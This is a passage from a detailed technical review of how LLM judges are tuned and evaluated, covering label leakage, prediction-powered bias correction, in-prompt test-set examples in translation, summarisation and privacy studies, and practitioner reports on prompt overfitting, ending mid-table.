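3. If they differ by less than a threshold, with some random noise added, the program returns only the development score.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score with noise and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the program gives no more answers.

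The developer learns very little about the held-out labels and so can't tune the prompt to them. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false result.

Few judge projects have enough labels to reuse a held-out set this way. To test 20 prompts with 95% confidence that every answer is within 5 points of the truth, allowing for one detected case of overfitting, a developer would need about 4.5 million held-out labels by the constants in Dwork and colleagues' theorem. Dwork and colleagues don't intend those constants for direct use, and their experiment worked with weaker settings, but it still used 10,000 held-out items. An earlier paper by the same group, *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), describes a method that needs data only in proportion to the square root of the number of questions asked. Even so, a developer with a few hundred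 labels does better to use the test set once and collect new labels for the next round.

### Correcting a judge's average score

A lenient judge overestimates the share of a system's responses that people would accept, but human labels for a small sample can reveal by how much. Prediction-powered inference makes this correction. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, apply it to judges:

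corrected score = judge's average on the unlabelled responses + average of (human label − judge's verdict) on the labelled ones

Judge A from the first section accepts every good response and half of the bad ones. People accept 60% of the responses and the judge accepts 80%. On a labelled sample, people's acceptance rate is on average 20 points lower than the judge's, so the corrected score is 80 − 20 = 60%, which matches the rate for people.

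The correction fails if the labelled sample also shaped the prompt. Suppose a fifth of the labelled responses are in the prompt and the judge copies their labels. It then accepts only 76% of the labelled responses but still accepts 80% of the unlabelled ones, so the correction shrinks to −16 points and the corrected score is 64%. If a retrieval program gives the judge the label of every response in the sample, the correction falls to zero and the score stays at 80%. Choosing the prompt on these labels has a similar but smaller effect, because the winning prompt probably made unusually few errors on them.

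Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from medical testing instead. Let *p* be the share of responses that the judge accepts, *q*₁ the share of good responses that it accepts and *q*₀ the share of bad responses that it rejects. Then

corrected score = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

For Judge A, this gives (0.80 + 0.50 − 1) / (0.50 + 1 − 1) = 0.60. With a fifth of the labels copied, *q*₀ appears to be 0.60 and the corrected score rises to 0.67, so this formula is even more sensitive to leakage here. But it stays accurate when the proportion of good responses differs between the labelled sample and the new data, as long as *q*₀ and *q*₁ stay the same. They may change for a new system whose mistakes are harder to spot.

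Precise corrections also need many labels. In one example from Lee, Zeng and colleagues, about 200 labels give a 95% confidence interval less than 10 points wide. The judge in that example accepts 30% of all responses and 30% of bad ones, so the corrected score is zero and the interval is narrower because it is cut off at zero. If the same judge accepted 50% of all responses, their formula would require nearly 900 labels, split evenly between good and bad responses, for an interval that narrow.

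In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) reduce the noise by restricting the judge's error rates to a plausible range, but this introduces some bias. They estimate the range from the labelled sample, so leaked labels could place it around the wrong values.

Leakage also makes the judge appear to save more human labels than it does. Dorner and colleagues show that an unbiased correction can multiply the value of the human labels by at most 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is now the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. For Judge A the limit is 1.6, so 100 labels are worth at most 160. With a fifth of the labels copied, the limit would appear to be 1.9. Dorner and colleagues also prove that the limit is at most 2 when the judge's agreement with the true labels is no higher than the evaluated model's score.

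Cross-fitting solves the problem here too, and Zrnic and Candès (2023) developed it for this purpose in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*. Each round's prompt grades all the unlabelled responses, but only the labelled ones that were not used to shape it. Both sets are then equally new to the prompt, so the average difference measures the prompt's real bias. Without this step, the same labels train and evaluate the predictor, which biases the correction (*Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference*, 2026).

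In Zrnic and Candès's experiments, cross-fitting gave narrower confidence intervals than setting some labels aside. But it multiplies the number of judge calls, so five prompts and 10,000 unlabelled responses require 50,000 verdicts. A developer who already has a closed test set can avoid the extra calls by also using its labels for the correction, provided that the labelled responses come from the system being measured and the prompt no longer changes.

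## Experiments that take examples from the test set

Some researchers deliberately put human labels from the test set into the judge's prompt. They leave out the label of the response being judged, but show the judge how people labelled other responses to the same question. The gains can be very large. These gains could come from knowledge about the question, from copying the verdicts, or from imitating the person who gave them. The most thorough of these experiments included controls to distinguish between these explanations.

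### The Specialist method

In *From Jack of All Trades to Master of One*, Finkelstein, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) used Gemini 1.5 Pro as a judge to find errors in translations without a reference translation. The judge had to mark errors as professional translators do under a scheme called MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics). They mark each faulty passage, give it a category such as mistranslation or grammar, and grade its severity.

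The data came from WMT, a yearly competition in which a dozen or more systems translate the same sentences. In the 2023 data, one translator marked all the translations of a given sentence, while other sentences went to other translators. The method, which Finkelstein and colleagues call Specialist, has four steps:

1. Take a sentence from the test set and a new system's translation of it.
2. Collect older systems' translations of the same sentence, with the errors that the translator marked in each.
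3. Put all of them into the prompt as labelled examples, followed by the new translation.
4. Have the judge mark the errors in the new translation, then start again with the next sentence and its own examples.

To test the method, Finkelstein and colleagues treated each system in turn as the new one and removed its ratings from the examples. That left 11 examples per prompt for English–German, containing about 35 marked errors in total, and 14 examples per prompt for Chinese–English.

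They scored the judge by comparing its marks with the translator's, character by character. Precision (P) is the share of the judge's marked characters that the translator also marked, and recall (R) is the share of the translator's marked characters that the judge found. A character with the wrong severity earns half credit. The two combine into

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

which is given here on a scale from 0 to 100. These are the results on the 2023 data, together with those of several controls:

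| What the judge saw | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, same translator (Specialist) | 45.71 | 57.47 |
| The same examples, shuffled across items | 31.49 | 37.80 |
| Examples from one different sentence, same translator | 22.85 | 31.27 |
| Specialist examples without the errors to be found | 38.32 | 50.72 |
| Same sentence, different translator | 30.80 | 38.83 |
| No judge: a program copies known errors | 27.59 | 36.52 |

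Specialist scored an average of 51.59 across the two language pairs, compared with 34.65 for the shuffled examples and 27.06 for examples from a single different sentence. The trained metric XCOMET, the best earlier system for marking errors, scored 33.50. Specialist also beat shuffled examples by 13 to 18 points when GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Gemini as the judge.

Finkelstein and colleagues suggest that shuffled examples did better than those from one different sentence because a shuffled set sometimes includes the sentence being judged, but the English–German set has 460 sentences, so only about 2% of prompts with 11 shuffled examples would contain one from the right sentence. More likely, 11 translations of a single unrelated sentence show fewer kinds of error than translations of 11 different ones. If so, the 27.06 understates what a shared translator contributes by itself.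 Examples from many other sentences, all marked by the right translator, would have measured that better.

### More than copying

Translation systems often make the same mistakes, so a judge could score well just by looking for known errors. Finkelstein and colleagues wrote a program, the Parrot, that uses the same examples as the judge and marks any passage in the new translation that matches a passage marked in one of them. It scored 27.59 and 36.52, slightly below the judge with shuffled examples.

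The judge beat the Parrot on both recall and precision, the two parts of F1. For English–German, its recall was 46.4 against 29.9, so it found errors that no example contained. In one Chinese sentence, a shopper has been frightened into deleting something from a list of favourites. Earlier translations had wrongly called it "music", "fun" or "items". The new one called it "games", and the judge marked that mistake too. The judge's precision was also higher (45.0 against 25.6), because it often left unmarked phrases that were wrong in another translation but right in the one being judged.

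In a harsher control, Finkelstein and colleagues deleted every mark in the examples whose text matched a true error in the new translation, and removed any example identical to the new translation. Specialist then kept about half of its advantage over shuffled examples for English–German and two thirds for Chinese–English. The control probably exaggerates the role of exact repetition, since deleting a mark makes a real error look acceptable. Even so, the judge relied heavily on the examples, as between 65% and 69% of the errors it marked matched, contained or were part of an error in them.

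Removing labelled examples that matched the translation being judged word for word reduced the average English–German prompt from 11.0 examples to 10.5. Excluding a system's own ratings therefore doesn't exclude all copies of its output. Future systems will also sometimes repeat old translations, and the old labels will then be useful. The measured score is too high only if future systems repeat old translations less often than competitors from the same year repeated one another's.

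### The same sentence, a different translator

Google also had two further rounds of labels for the 2023 data, in which another translator from the same pool labelled each translation. Finkelstein and colleagues replaced the examples' labels with those from the second round and kept scoring the judge against the first. F1 fell to 30.80 and 38.83, about the same as with shuffled examples. Nearly all of the gain disappeared, even though the examples were still other translations of the right sentence, labelled by a professional.

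The translators' agreement with one another gives a baseline for the judge. For English–German, the second and third rounds agreed with the first at an F1 of 34.91 and 38.46, and for Chinese–English at 38.68 and 39.16. With another translator's examples, the judge was within a few points of this human level for one language pair and matched it for the other. With the scoring translator's own examples, it agreed with that translator far more closely than other professionals did. Agreement was higher with a translator's own examples for all ten English–German translators, with F1 scores between 0.37 and 0.51, compared with 0.26 to 0.36 with someone else's.

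So the judge does more than copy, but its gain depends on the examples and the scoring labels coming from the same rater. Translators differ in how strict they are and in which awkward phrases they mark. Someone who objects to a phrase in one translation will probably object to its equivalent in the next, so a capable model can infer from a dozen examples how that one person will mark other translations.

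The 2024 data happen to allow a test of this explanation, because the same translator marked all translations of a given sentence for English–German and Japanese–Chinese, but not for English–Spanish. Specialist scored 16.9 points higher than with shuffled examples for German, 10.7 higher for Japanese–Chinese and only about 6 higher for Spanish. (The Spanish figure is approximate because the published breakdown repeats the German baseline in the Spanish row. The published average implies a Spanish baseline of about 20.8.) When the judge gave a score from 0 to 100 instead of marking errors, its accuracy in ranking pairs of translations rose from 48.0% to 56.8% for German but only from 68.4% to 68.6% for Spanish. The Spanish prompts also contained fewer marked errors, about 6 compared with 23 for German, so the mixture of translators may not be the only cause of the smaller Spanish gains.

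A similar judge for MT-Bench, where many people voted, did not perform significantly better than with shuffled examples either. Shuffled examples had already raised its performance above the level of agreement among the human graders, and Finkelstein and colleagues argue that the dataset can't measure improvements beyond that level.

The same limit applies to the test with different translators. Shuffled examples already brought the judge within 3 to 7 points of human agreement for English–German and about 1 point for Chinese–English. A judge that had learned to find real errors from the second round's labels could have shown little improvement, because the first round's translators did not mark every error. When Finkelstein and colleagues merged the marks from the second and third rounds in the examples, recall rose from 30.7 to 36.6 for English–German and from 41.3 to 53.9 for Chinese–English,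 but precision fell and F1 barely changed. They suspect that many of the apparent false alarms were real errors that the first translator had missed.

*MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) gives that suspicion some support. In the study, translators reviewed existing error marks on news translations from the same competition. Those who unknowingly reviewed their own earlier marks kept more than 80% of them, but added new ones equal to 30% of the original number for Chinese–English and 41% for English–German. When the marks were a colleague's, translators kept only 62% for Chinese–English and 67% for English–German. Translators are thus fairly consistent with themselves but miss many errors, so a judge can match one translator closely without finding all the errors.

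Agreement between separate translators also rose, from an F1 of 0.31–0.35 to 0.36–0.39, when both sets of marks had gone through a second review. Riley and colleagues therefore suggest re-annotated human marks as a better standard for judges that locate errors. Neither study scores Specialist against such marks from people who supplied none of its examples. Doing so would show whether it finds more real errors or only more of those that one translator would mark.

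However, the reviewers should not start from the output of the judge under test. When Riley and colleagues inserted artificial errors, reviewers left 13% of them unchanged in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German. A judge's mistakes could get into the human labels in the same way and then be counted as correct when the judge is tested.

### Where the reuse of test sets justifies the method

Finkelstein and colleagues defend their use of test labels on the grounds that developers measure their systems on a few standard test sets that seldom change. The judge therefore has to be accurate on those sentences for each new system, and its accuracy on other sentences matters less. The labels are also a one-off expense. Three labelled translations per sentence were enough to beat XCOMET, and the benefit of adding more levelled off at about 7 for English–German and 12 for Chinese–English.

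This is a good defence for a team that compares successive versions of its own system on a fixed test set and accepts one translator's standard for each sentence. It doesn't apply to new sentences, and it doesn't show that the 54% improvement over XCOMET reflects better judging in general, because XCOMET had no labels for these sentences.

Even for the intended use, the test is somewhat easier than the real task, because the held-out systems date from the same period as the systems in the examples, and later systems will make fewer of the same mistakes. Finkelstein and colleagues found that the judge tended to be less accurate on the best systems, with or without same-sentence examples. Using only older systems' translations as examples for judging newer ones would show how quickly the labels go out of date. A team that keeps choosing the version the judge prefers may also end up tuning its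 system to one translator's preferences.

### What later translation metrics kept

A Google team with several of the same members used the prompt format without the examples in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025). They left the examples out because they were training the open-weight model Gemma 3 27B specifically to mark translation errors. They were also preparing an entry for that year's WMT competition, and a method that needs older labels for the same sentences is of little use on a new test set.

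Their results put the Specialist scores in an interesting light. One version of the model trained on earlier years only and scored 25.28 on the Japanese–Chinese translations from 2024. Another version also trained on the 2024 labels for that language pair, and scored 37.09. Juraska and colleagues say that the second figure indicates how much the model memorised, not how good it is. Specialist had scored 37.16 on the same language pair and year. (The two studies report the same XCOMET score, 14.30, so the figures should be comparable.)

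The two scores are nearly equal, although the trained model had the labels of the scored translations in its training data and Specialist was given only labels for other translations of the same sentences. Direct leakage could produce a score above 37, because the trained model had gone through its data only about twice and was far from memorising it all. A score like this on familiar sentences can't be read as a score on new ones, however the model got the labels.

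Gemma 3 without any such training scored 28.42 on Japanese–Chinese, better than the version trained on earlier years. Juraska and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the task and to raters' behaviour, which varies widely between years and languages. A judge that has learned the habits of one group of raters may do worse with the next group. But the model's score also rose on English–Spanish, which they had kept out of the training data, so some of what it learned from the 2024 labels did transfer.

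### Nine other summaries of the same article

The same design works for finding unsupported claims in summaries. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) used 75 articles, each summarised by ten language models. (In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, a model answers from documents it has been given.) Annotators had marked the unsupported passages and linked them to the article. The judge, FaithJudge, received the annotations for nine of the summaries and judged whether the tenth was faithful.

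As a judge, OpenAI's o3-mini reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0% with examples, compared with 68.8% for the best of three prompts without them. GPT-4o improved from 65.9% to 79.5%, but the small Llama 3.1 8B did not improve (60.9% and 60.8%). More examples made o3-mini much better at catching unfaithful summaries and slightly more likely to flag faithful ones. It was still somewhat lenient, as it missed 74 of 396 unfaithful summaries and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 faithful ones.

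These gains may be larger than they would be on ordinary articles. The dataset's makers picked articles on which automatic detectors, including GPT-4o, disagreed, so prompts without examples did unusually badly. On three other datasets, GPT-4o scored between 75% and 85% without examples.

Tamber and colleagues did not test examples from other articles or other annotators, so it is unknown how much of the gain comes from using the same article or the same annotators. Knowledge of the article probably matters more here than in translation. If several models have made errors about the same passage, annotations that identify the passage and the false claim will help the judge with the next summary of that article, whoever wrote the annotations. One of the paper's graphs includes a condition in which the judge also saw the annotations for the summary it was judging. The paper marks this condition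 with an asterisk and a note, which keeps readers from mistaking it for a result on new summaries.

### One classifier for each search topic

Search researchers have used labels from the test set in this way for longer, because people can label only some of the documents for each query. A new search engine will find others, and researchers usually count these unlabelled documents as irrelevant, which penalises the new engine.

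MacAvaney and Soldaini (2023), in *One-Shot Labeling for Automatic Relevance Estimation*, assumed that people had found just one relevant document per query. They had models estimate the relevance of every other document by comparing it with that one. They required a human label because a model that judges relevance without one could also serve as a search engine, and would favour engines built on it. Their prompted model, Flan-T5, was poor at individual labels, with an F1 of at most 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. But on the 2019 data, the ranking of search systems based on its labels had a Kendall's tau of 0.90 with the human ranking, compared with −0.20 when unlabelled documents counted as irrelevant.

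In *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*, Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025) went much further and trained a separate classifier for each search topic. One person had labelled all the documents for a topic, and the classifier was trained on between 64 and 256 of those labels. The classifier is a small set of extra weights added to an existing ranking model, so it isn't a prompted judge. Gienapp and colleagues describe the training as deliberate overfitting to one assessor's idea of relevance on one topic.

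On the topics of a 2020 competition, the classifiers' labels had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81 to 0.88 with the human labels. Five prompted language models, with two prompts each, reached only 0.32 to 0.58. Gienapp and colleagues calculated alpha on all the labels, which seem to include those used for training, so copying may explain part of the gap. It can't explain all of the classifiers' success, because in a separate experiment on 47 older topics, with 80% of the labels used for training and the rest for testing, fully trained models had an average F1 above 0.88.

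They also gave the prompted models eight labelled documents from the same topic, half of them relevant. This is close to what Finkelstein and colleagues did, but alpha rose by an average of only 0.006 across the ten combinations of model and prompt. With one of the prompts, four of the five models gained about 0.03, while the fifth, Ministral 3, fell from 0.49 to 0.32. Ministral 3 rose from 0.33 to 0.47 with the other prompt.

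One likely reason for the difference is how closely the examples resemble the item being judged. Two translations of a sentence share most of their content and often a mistake, whereas two documents on one topic may have little in common beyond the topic. Eight documents are too few to convey an assessor's cutoff across such varied material, though 64 are evidently enough. The experiment doesn't show that training is better than prompting with the same labels, because no prompted model received more than eight of them.

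Gienapp and colleagues say that each classifier is valid only for its own topic and that any comparison must rescore every system with the enlarged set of labels. They also forbid building a classifier into a search engine, since that would amount to training on the test set. They say the classifiers avoid the circularity of prompted judges because they can't act as general-purpose search engines. But a developer who only wants a good score just needs an engine that works on the test topics, so only the rule against building classifiers into search engines prevents circularity here. Each topic had a single assessor, so the high agreement is again agreement with that person.

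### Crowd labels for the response being judged

In the studies so far, the examples and the scoring labels came from the same rater or pool of raters. Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *PrivacyAlign*. Their dataset has 1,350 scenarios in which an AI agent has to send a message for a user, each with two candidate messages. Crowd workers marked whether each message leaked sensitive information or omitted something the task needed, and explained why. In one scenario, a charity worker wants to request a grant, and a message that mentions the charity's bank balance counts as a leak.

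The researchers labelled 30 of the test scenarios themselves, which gave 60 responses with an independent standard. Four judges then graded each response under three conditions. They saw no crowd labels, or the other response to the same scenario with its crowd labels, or both responses with their crowd labels, including those for the response being judged. These are the kappas with the researchers' labels:

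| Judge | Leaks: none → other response → both | Omissions: none → other response → both |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.44 → 0.55 → 0.62 | 0.27 → 0.26 → 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.33 → 0.46 → 0.58 | 0.19 → 0.41 → 0.44 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.43 → 0.49 → 0.58 | 0.38 → 0.35 → 0.50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 → 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.31 → 0.45 → 0.49 |
| Mean | 0.45 → 0.54 → 0.59 | 0.29 → 0.37 → 0.47 |
| Crowd majority, no judge | 0.62 | 0.39 |

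In the third condition, the judge is scored against the researchers' verdicts, which never enter the prompt. But the prompt does include other people's verdicts on the response being graded, which would not be available for a new response. For leaks, the judges' mean of 0.59 is no better than the 0.62 that the crowd's majority verdict achieved without a judge, so the judges added nothing detectable to the labels they were given. For omissions, they improved on the majority verdict (0.47 against 0.39). Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that the supplied labels account for part of the third condition's result, and treat the second condition as more representative.

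The second condition is also more interesting because the judge couldn't gain by imitating the people who set the standard. Mean kappa for leaks still rose from 0.45 to 0.54, which suggests that some of what the judge learns from same-source labels is shared by different people, perhaps which details are sensitive in a given scenario. The evidence is thin, though. With 60 responses, a kappa near 0.54 has a standard error of about 0.11 if chance agreement is one half. The comparison between conditions is more precise because both use the same responses, but a few changed verdicts could still produce much of the difference.

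The second condition also added both the other response and its labels. A judge can find what one message left out by comparing it with another, even if nobody has labelled either. The crowd workers judged omissions largely this way, since they saw the two messages but not the agent's full records. The baseline had no examples, whereas Finkelstein and colleagues compared their method with a prompt that already had 11. Showing the judge the other response without labels in one condition, and labelled responses from a different scenario in another, would separate these effects.

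On fresh responses from 12 models, the crowd labels raised the mean kappa between pairs of judges from 0.47 to 0.71 for leaks and from 0.25 to 0.44 for omissions. Judges that read the same labels tend to agree more whether or not the labels are right. The rise of 0.24 for leaks is more than twice the 0.09 rise in the judges' agreement with the researchers' own verdicts in the second condition.

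## Reports from projects that tuned a judge on human labels

Developers who tune a judge for one product usually want to get it working rather than run an experiment, so their published reports have few controls. The reports still show how people revise prompts in practice, and some show what happened to the measured agreement when new labels or new kinds of data arrived.

### Revising by hand

hamel.dev's *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* describes a common manual method. Its author, Hamel Husain, has helped more than 30 companies set up evaluations, and Willison (2024) recommended the guide on his programming blog. One expert passes or fails a sample of responses and writes a critique of each. The developer puts some of these into the prompt as labelled examples, compares the judge's verdicts with the expert's, and rewrites the prompt where they differ.

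Husain used this method at the software company Honeycomb, on a feature that turns plain-English requests into database queries. After three rounds, the judge agreed with the expert, Phillip Carter, more than 90% of the time. About half of the queries were bad, so 90% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.8.

The guide doesn't say whether each round used new queries. Husain recommends unseen data, but for measuring the product's error rate once the judge is ready. If the rounds shared queries, the 90% agreement was measured partly on cases he had already used to fix the prompt, and may be too high. After the first two rounds he also tends to look for cases that resemble earlier errors, which would make the measured agreement too low, so the net bias is unclear.

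Reading the judge's output can also shift the expert's standard towards the judge's. Carter read the judge's critiques between rounds and realised that he had been inconsistent about some edge cases. His later labels may well have been better, but they were no longer independent of the judge. An expert who labels the final test set without seeing the judge's output avoids this problem.

### One prompt, five judges

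Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, also revised a prompt by hand, but kept a held-out set. To test whether language models distort facts that are open to doubt, they had nine models turn short structured facts (some true, some false and some about invented things) into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian. A judge then scored each sentence from 1 to 5 for how faithfully it expressed the facts.

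They tuned the judge in four steps:

1. DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview scored the sentences with an initial prompt, and the researchers used its scores to pick a varied sample of 540.
2. They labelled the sample themselves without seeing those scores, with one final label per sentence.
3. They revised the prompt repeatedly to bring DeepSeek's scores closer to the labels.
4. They froze the prompt, labelled another 108 sentences and ran five judges on both samples.

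The table shows weighted kappa, which here counts a disagreement by the square of its size, and the share of scores that matched the human label exactly:

| Judge | Kappa, 540 tuning items | Kappa, 108 held-out items | Exact matches, tuning → held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low reasoning effort | 0.776 | 0.755 | 67.6% → 70.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 0.744 | 0.739 | 66.7% → 69.4% |
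| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 65.7% → 71.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low effort | 0.700 | 0.750 | 65.4% → 71.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 | 54.8% → 48.1% |

Only DeepSeek, the judge used for tuning, did much worse on the held-out items. Kochelka and colleagues suspect overfitting. Each revision addressed mistakes that DeepSeek had made on the 540 sentences, and wording that fixes those mistakes may not prevent others. The other judges make different mistakes, so the revisions were unlikely to inflate their scores on the tuning sample.

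It is also unlikely that the held-out sentences were harder or that the annotators had become stricter. Either change should have lowered every judge's agreement with the human labels, but the other four judges agreed with them slightly more often on the held-out sentences.

Chance is harder to rule out as an explanation for DeepSeek's drop. If weighted kappa behaves roughly like a correlation, the drop of 0.205 is a little more than twice its standard error of about 0.09. The drop in exact matches is 6.7 points, with a standard error of about 5. Variation between runs is a smaller concern, since two further runs on the 540 sentences gave kappas of 0.592 and 0.568.

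A few very large errors may account for much of the drop in kappa, because a four-point disagreement counts 16 times as much as a one-point disagreement. Across the project, DeepSeek and Kimi differed by four points on 3,337 sentences, 80% of them in Upper Sorbian. In many of these cases, they disagreed about whether the sentence was in the right language. The held-out sample had only 27 sentences in Upper Sorbian, so a few such verdicts could have changed DeepSeek's kappa substantially.

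Overfitting also doesn't explain why DeepSeek had the lowest agreement on the sentences used to tune its prompt. The sampling probably contributed. Most sentences deserved a high score, so a sample with many sentences that DeepSeek had first scored low probably contained many of its mistakes. The held-out sample was chosen the same way, which would lower agreement there too, but the revisions could address only the mistakes in the tuning sample. Scores for the initial prompt on both samples would show how much the revisions improved agreement on the tuning sample and how much of that gain was lost on the held-out sample.

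Copied labels can't be the cause, because the final prompt contains eight worked examples, which would make up only 1.5% of the tuning sample even if all eight came from it.

The choice of judge changed the project's main result. DeepSeek scored sentences about false facts 0.177 points lower than sentences about true ones, while with Kimi the difference was 0.049 points. This was hard to foresee from the tuning sample, where 81% of DeepSeek's scores were within one point of the human label. Kochelka and colleagues chose Kimi for its combination of agreement and cost. They looked at the held-out labels when choosing, but Kimi didn't have the highest kappa, so selection probably inflated its agreement score very little.

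### Ten evaluation items

In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026) used a program to add the examples. Their judge grades ChatInvent, AstraZeneca's drug discovery assistant. Five experts scored 30 of its answers for completeness, relevance, clarity of structure and whether the assistant stayed within its role, and the majority score became the label.

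The program, LabeledFewShot, builds examples from labelled data and inserts them into the prompt. It received 20 of the 30 answers, and the final prompt contained eight examples. On the other 10 answers, mean alignment rose from 0.800 to 0.862. Alignment is one point for an exact match with the experts, half a point for a score one step away and zero for a score two steps away.

Across 40 scores, four for each of ten answers, the judge's total rose from 32 points to 34.5. That is a net correction of five one-step errors, which could all have come from two answers. Even in the most favourable case, where the judge improved on five answers and got worse on none, a change that was equally likely to help or harm each answer would move all five in the same direction one time in 16. The result could therefore reflect a useful gain or no gain.

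It is unclear whether selection added to the gain. Granqvist and colleagues compare one optimiser with no optimiser and don't mention trying others. If they tried only this one, they didn't use the 10 answers to choose it. They did choose the judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, from four candidates by its agreement on all 30 answers, including those 10. But they made that choice with the original prompt, so any luck in the model's agreement would have inflated the 0.800 more than the 0.862.

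The 0.800 is also odd because it implies 16 one-step errors on the 10 evaluation answers. The untuned judge differed from the majority in 16 scores across all 30 answers, always by one step, so the 20 training answers would have to contain no errors. The two figures may come from different runs, but the study doesn't explain the discrepancy.

Tuning and evaluation overlap in two other ways. Tuning reduced the number of cases where the judge was too strict about completeness from seven to five. The published averages fit this count only if it covers all 30 answers, including the eight whose labels were in the prompt, so copying two of those labels would be enough to produce the improvement. The project's 100 test questions also consist of 20 questions in five wordings each, and Granqvist and colleagues don't say that they kept all wordings of a question on the same side of the split. For some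 of the 10 answers, the prompt may therefore have included an example based on another wording of the same question.

The second overlap matters less for the project's own purpose, because the tuned judge then graded answers to the other 70 questions, which are rewordings of the same 20. It rated 43% of those answers complete. The experts would probably have rated somewhat more of them complete, because the untuned judge was stricter than the experts every time they disagreed about completeness in the 30 labelled answers, and tuning removed only some of that strictness.

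### A loop that rewrites the rubric

An optimiser can also rewrite a judge's instructions, and it can keep doing so after the judge goes into use. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) tested several such optimisers in *PromptOps*, on a judge for online shops' chatbots. People had scored the chatbots' replies from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation, and each reply's label was the average of its three scores. The judge graded streams of 500 replies, and its error was the average distance between its grades and the labels.

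The simplest of the programs to rewrite instructions, Rubric Synthesis, works as follows:

1. The judge scores each new reply with the current prompt. The human label arrives afterwards and joins the record.
2. After 20 replies, and then at growing intervals, the program starts an optimisation pass. It takes the replies labelled since the last pass as training items and the previous pass's training items as a development set. (In the first pass, the same items serve as both.)
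3. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, reads up to 21 or 32 of the training items, depending on the setting, and writes 12 rubrics. Six are new and six revise the current one.
4. The judge scores a small batch from the development set with each of the 12 rubrics and with the current one. The batch has 5, 16 or 32 items.
5. The program keeps the rubric with the best result, and the judge uses it until the next pass.

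A batch of five items can barely distinguish 13 rubrics, so the winning rubric's score on that batch will usually be too good. Kleinkop and colleagues avoid this bias by reporting the judge's error on later replies, which the judge scored before those replies' labels entered the loop. They also tuned the programs' settings on 49 separate replies. However, they used the same benchmark to narrow 23 configurations down to six for each judge, so the finalists' results may still be slightly too good.

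On the later replies, most of the finalists reduced the error considerably, but the gains often disappeared when the mix of replies changed. In one part of the study, the distribution of human scores shifted abruptly after the 214th reply. The table shows the median reduction in error, compared with the original prompt, on the type of stream where the shift hurt the rewritten rubrics most. A negative figure means the tuned prompt did worse than the original.

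| Judge and what the program changed | Replies 164–214, before the shift | 215–265, just after it | 266–417, after the next pass | 418–500, after the last pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano, rubric | 55% | −78% | −106% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, labelled examples | 12% | 12% | 12% | 7% |
| Gemma 4, rubric | 51% | −22% | −20% | 42% |
| Gemma 4, labelled examples | 43% | 24% | 34% | 50% |

(The programs' settings differ between rows, so the rows are only loosely comparable.)

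With a rewritten rubric, GPT-5.4 nano's error was at first less than half what it was with the original prompt, but it later rose to almost 1.8 times the original level. The next optimisation pass was expected to repair the prompt, but afterwards the error was more than twice the original level. Kleinkop and colleagues say that the pattern is consistent with specialisation to the earlier replies but doesn't prove overfitting.

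The loop's schedule suggests a more specific cause. The next pass, at reply 265, used the previous pass's training items (replies 96 to 163) as its development set. These all came from before the shift, so the program chose among the 13 rubrics using only the old kind of reply. The development set first included the new kind of reply in the last pass, at reply 417, and the rubric recovered after that pass.

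These development items were labelled and separate from the current pass's training items, but the wrong rubric still scored better on them because they no longer represented the replies the judge had to grade. A held-out set drawn from the same old replies would have had the same fault, since holding items out protects against leakage but not against a change in the data.

Labelled examples gave smaller gains with GPT-5.4 nano, but in this comparison neither judge did worse with them than with the original prompt. This may be because an example shows the right score for one reply, while a rewritten rubric can move the boundary between scores for every reply.

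Starting a pass when the judge's recent error grew too large worked better than starting passes on a fixed schedule. On another type of stream, the most responsive setting lowered the overall error of the medium-sized version of Rubric Synthesis from 0.53 to 0.47. But this approach needs a steady supply of human labels. Every reply in the experiment received a label immediately, and a company that could do the same would have little need for a judge.

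### Choosing among 4,480 judges

With enough labels, a developer can search much more widely and still measure the result properly. *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (Salinas, Swelam and Hutter, 2025) compared 4,480 judges that picked the better of two chatbot responses or called a tie. The labels were votes by the chatbots' users. The judges combined 80 prompts, seven open-weight models, four temperatures (which control how random the output is) and a choice of whether to average over both orders of the responses.

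The researchers split 6,548 instructions at random into 3,548 for choosing judges and 3,000 for testing them. All the judges graded 400 of the first group. The best 1,200 judges, ranked on both agreement and cost, went on to 1,200 instructions, and the best 400 of those to all 3,548. The researchers then took the judge with the highest agreement in each of three size classes and scored it on the test instructions:

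| Judge | Agreement with people | Cost per 1,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the longer response | 0.42 | – |
| Tuned, under 10 billion parameters | 0.45 | $0.21 |
| Tuned, medium | 0.47 | $0.48 |
| Tuned, large | 0.49 | $0.48 |
| Existing prompt (Arena-Hard) with GPT-4o mini | 0.50 | $1.20 |

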